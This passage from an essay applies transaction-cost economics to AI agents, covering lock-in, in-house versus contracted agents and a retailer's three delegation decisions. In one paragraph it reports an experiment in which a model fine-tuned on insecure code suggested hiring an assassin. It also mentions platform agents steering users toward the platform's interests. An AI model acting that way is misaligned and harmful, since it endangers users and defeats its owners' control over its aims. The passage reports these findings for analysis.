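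Standard protocols reduce the cost of connecting a new agent, but they do not transfer the memory that the old agent has built up over a year's work for one customer. That memory makes it more costly to bring a replacement up to date, so two suppliers that were equal before signing are no longer equal. Williamson considered this change from open competition to mutual dependence fundamental. The lower cost of connection probably matters more for simple tasks, and the cost of replacing memory probably matters more in long relationships.

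The user can also become dependent on whoever supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform supplies. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards the platform's interests and is hard to take elsewhere. In LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Shahidi says that either kind could prevail, depending on what firms build and what access regulators protect.

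Suppliers face a similar risk. A specialised legal or accounting service may reach its customers through a general-purpose agent that decides which tools to use. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out that an open protocol doesn't stop the agent's provider from building a substitute, changing which services the agent tries first, or learning from the traffic. OpenAI, for example, decided on its own to end its 2023 plugin programme. Hydari and Muzaffar add that a supplier can take its interface elsewhere but may not keep its economic position.

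### What in-house means for AI agents

A firm's own agent usually runs on another company's model. Klotz calls building software with AI a hybrid because the firm owns the code but depends on an outside provider for the system that writes and maintains it. A firm can reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then needs people who can operate the model.

Even when coding is cheap, some software is not worth building. Klotz cites a common estimate that running and maintaining software accounts for 60% to 80% of its lifetime cost. If development makes up 30% and AI cuts it by 90%, the total falls by only 27%. Software vendors can also use AI to lower their prices or improve their products. Klotz concludes that building has become most attractive for simple utilities and for software that distinguishes a firm from its competitors, while regulated and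 critical systems are mostly still better to buy.

Running the agents on both sides of a task solves several contract problems. If the retailer runs one agent that prepares the review files and another that labels them, it can read both logs to find out which agent scrambled the star ratings, without having to convince an arbitrator. When a regulator orders it to delete reviews by minors, it can change both agents' instructions without renegotiating a price. If the labeling is careless, it can retrain the labeling agent or switch to another model.

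Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may give firms a reason to grow, because agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers could in principle design them not to shirk, whereas people communicate slowly and often dislike work. But they stress that an owner cannot be sure what goals its agents are pursuing. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user who was having trouble with a spouse hire an assassin. An owner therefore has much less control over its agents' aims than over their training, and retraining an agent to fix one fault may create another.

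Common ownership also removes some protections. The retailer has nobody to claim damages from when its own agent fails. If it uses copies of one model to label reviews and to check the labels, the copies may misread the same sarcastic reviews. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents can make correlated errors, so a firm that does its own labelling may still want to buy the checking from someone else.

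### Will firms grow or shrink?

Recent predictions differ even on the direction of change. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which AI makes it cheaper to keep different skills in one firm, until a few large firms that operate in many industries suddenly replace an economy of many specialists. They also expect firms to have an advantage if their agents produce data that improves all their other agents.

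Klein and Wieczorek, who run a company in this field, predict smaller firms, but only where knowledge changes fast, switching costs are low and standard protocols exist. Their argument also requires that the cost of checking a task grow more slowly than the number of agents involved, which is a demanding condition. For example, finding the inconsistency among the five labelling agents that each defined "negative" differently means comparing up to ten pairs.

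*Structural Dissolution* (2026) argues that the choice between firm and market disappears once a computer system does the coordinating. This assumes that coordination is the only problem. A shared system could match the retailer with the data company and schedule the work, but the retailer would still want a low price and the data company a high one. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a more cautious view from an article in *California Management Review*, in which agents change the boundaries of firms without removing the reason for having firms, and too many agents can create new coordination failures.

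The earlier example helps explain the disagreement. It matters whether the cost of negotiating a contract falls further than the cost of setting up in-house work.

| | Purchase is cheapest | Contract is cheapest | In-house is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original costs** | k below 8 | k from 8 to 12 | k above 12 |
| **Contract costs 1 instead of 2** | k below 4 | k from 4 to 16 | k above 16 |
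| **In-house costs 2 instead of 5** | k below 4 | Never | k above 4 |

Firms contract out more work when contracts become cheaper to draft, but do more in-house when their own agents become cheaper to run. If both costs fall as shown, the second effect is stronger, and there is again no range in which contracting is the best choice. In practice, these costs will change differently for different tasks, so a general forecast is likely to be wrong for many firms.

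### Three tasks

The same calculation can guide a retailer that wants to delegate a one-off translation, a data pipeline and a customer support agent. Suppose the translation exposes $200 of specialised investment to bargaining, the pipeline $800 a month and the support agent $2,000 a month. With the original set-up costs, the first year looks like this, in thousands of dollars:

| | Purchase | Long-term contract | In-house |
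|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off translation** | 0.1 | 2.05 | 5 |
| **Data pipeline** | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| **Support agent** | 12 | 8 | 5 |

**The translation** is of a product manual that the retailer needs in Portuguese. The translator learns almost nothing that is useful only to this retailer, and many others could do the job, so the retailer should buy the translation. If nobody at the company reads Portuguese, a second agent can check a sample for a small fee. But the retailer should pay a qualified person to review and sign the safety warnings, because a mistake there could injure someone and the retailer would be held responsible.

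**The data pipeline** collects new reviews every night, labels them and loads them into the retailer's sales system. The supplier gradually learns the file formats and the exceptions, and the formats change several times a year. A long-term contract is slightly cheaper than the alternatives here. It should include a formula for pricing new formats and a notice period long enough to run a replacement alongside the old agent.

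The retailer should also keep its own written, tested copy of the pipeline's rules. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "rule debt" for the later cost of decision rules that have moved into prompts, where they have no owner, version history or tests. A new supplier can connect to a standard interface in an afternoon, but it cannot apply exceptions that exist only in the old supplier's prompts. If AI cut the cost of setting up in-house work to 2, the retailer would do better to run the pipeline itself, even if a contract then cost only 1 to negotiate.

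**The support agent** answers customers and offers refunds. The retailer trains it on years of past conversations, and it becomes more useful as it learns which problems recur. New kinds of complaint keep appearing, and a customer who gets a poor answer may leave without saying why, so an outside supplier's quality would be hard to prove. All this favours running the agent in-house. The retailer can still rent the underlying model, provided it keeps the conversations, the agent's memory and a set of test cases, and regularly tries them on a rival model.

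A small retailer without engineers may have to hire a supplier anyway. It should then insist on receiving the same records in a usable format throughout the contract. If it asks for them only when it wants to leave, the supplier can charge for them.
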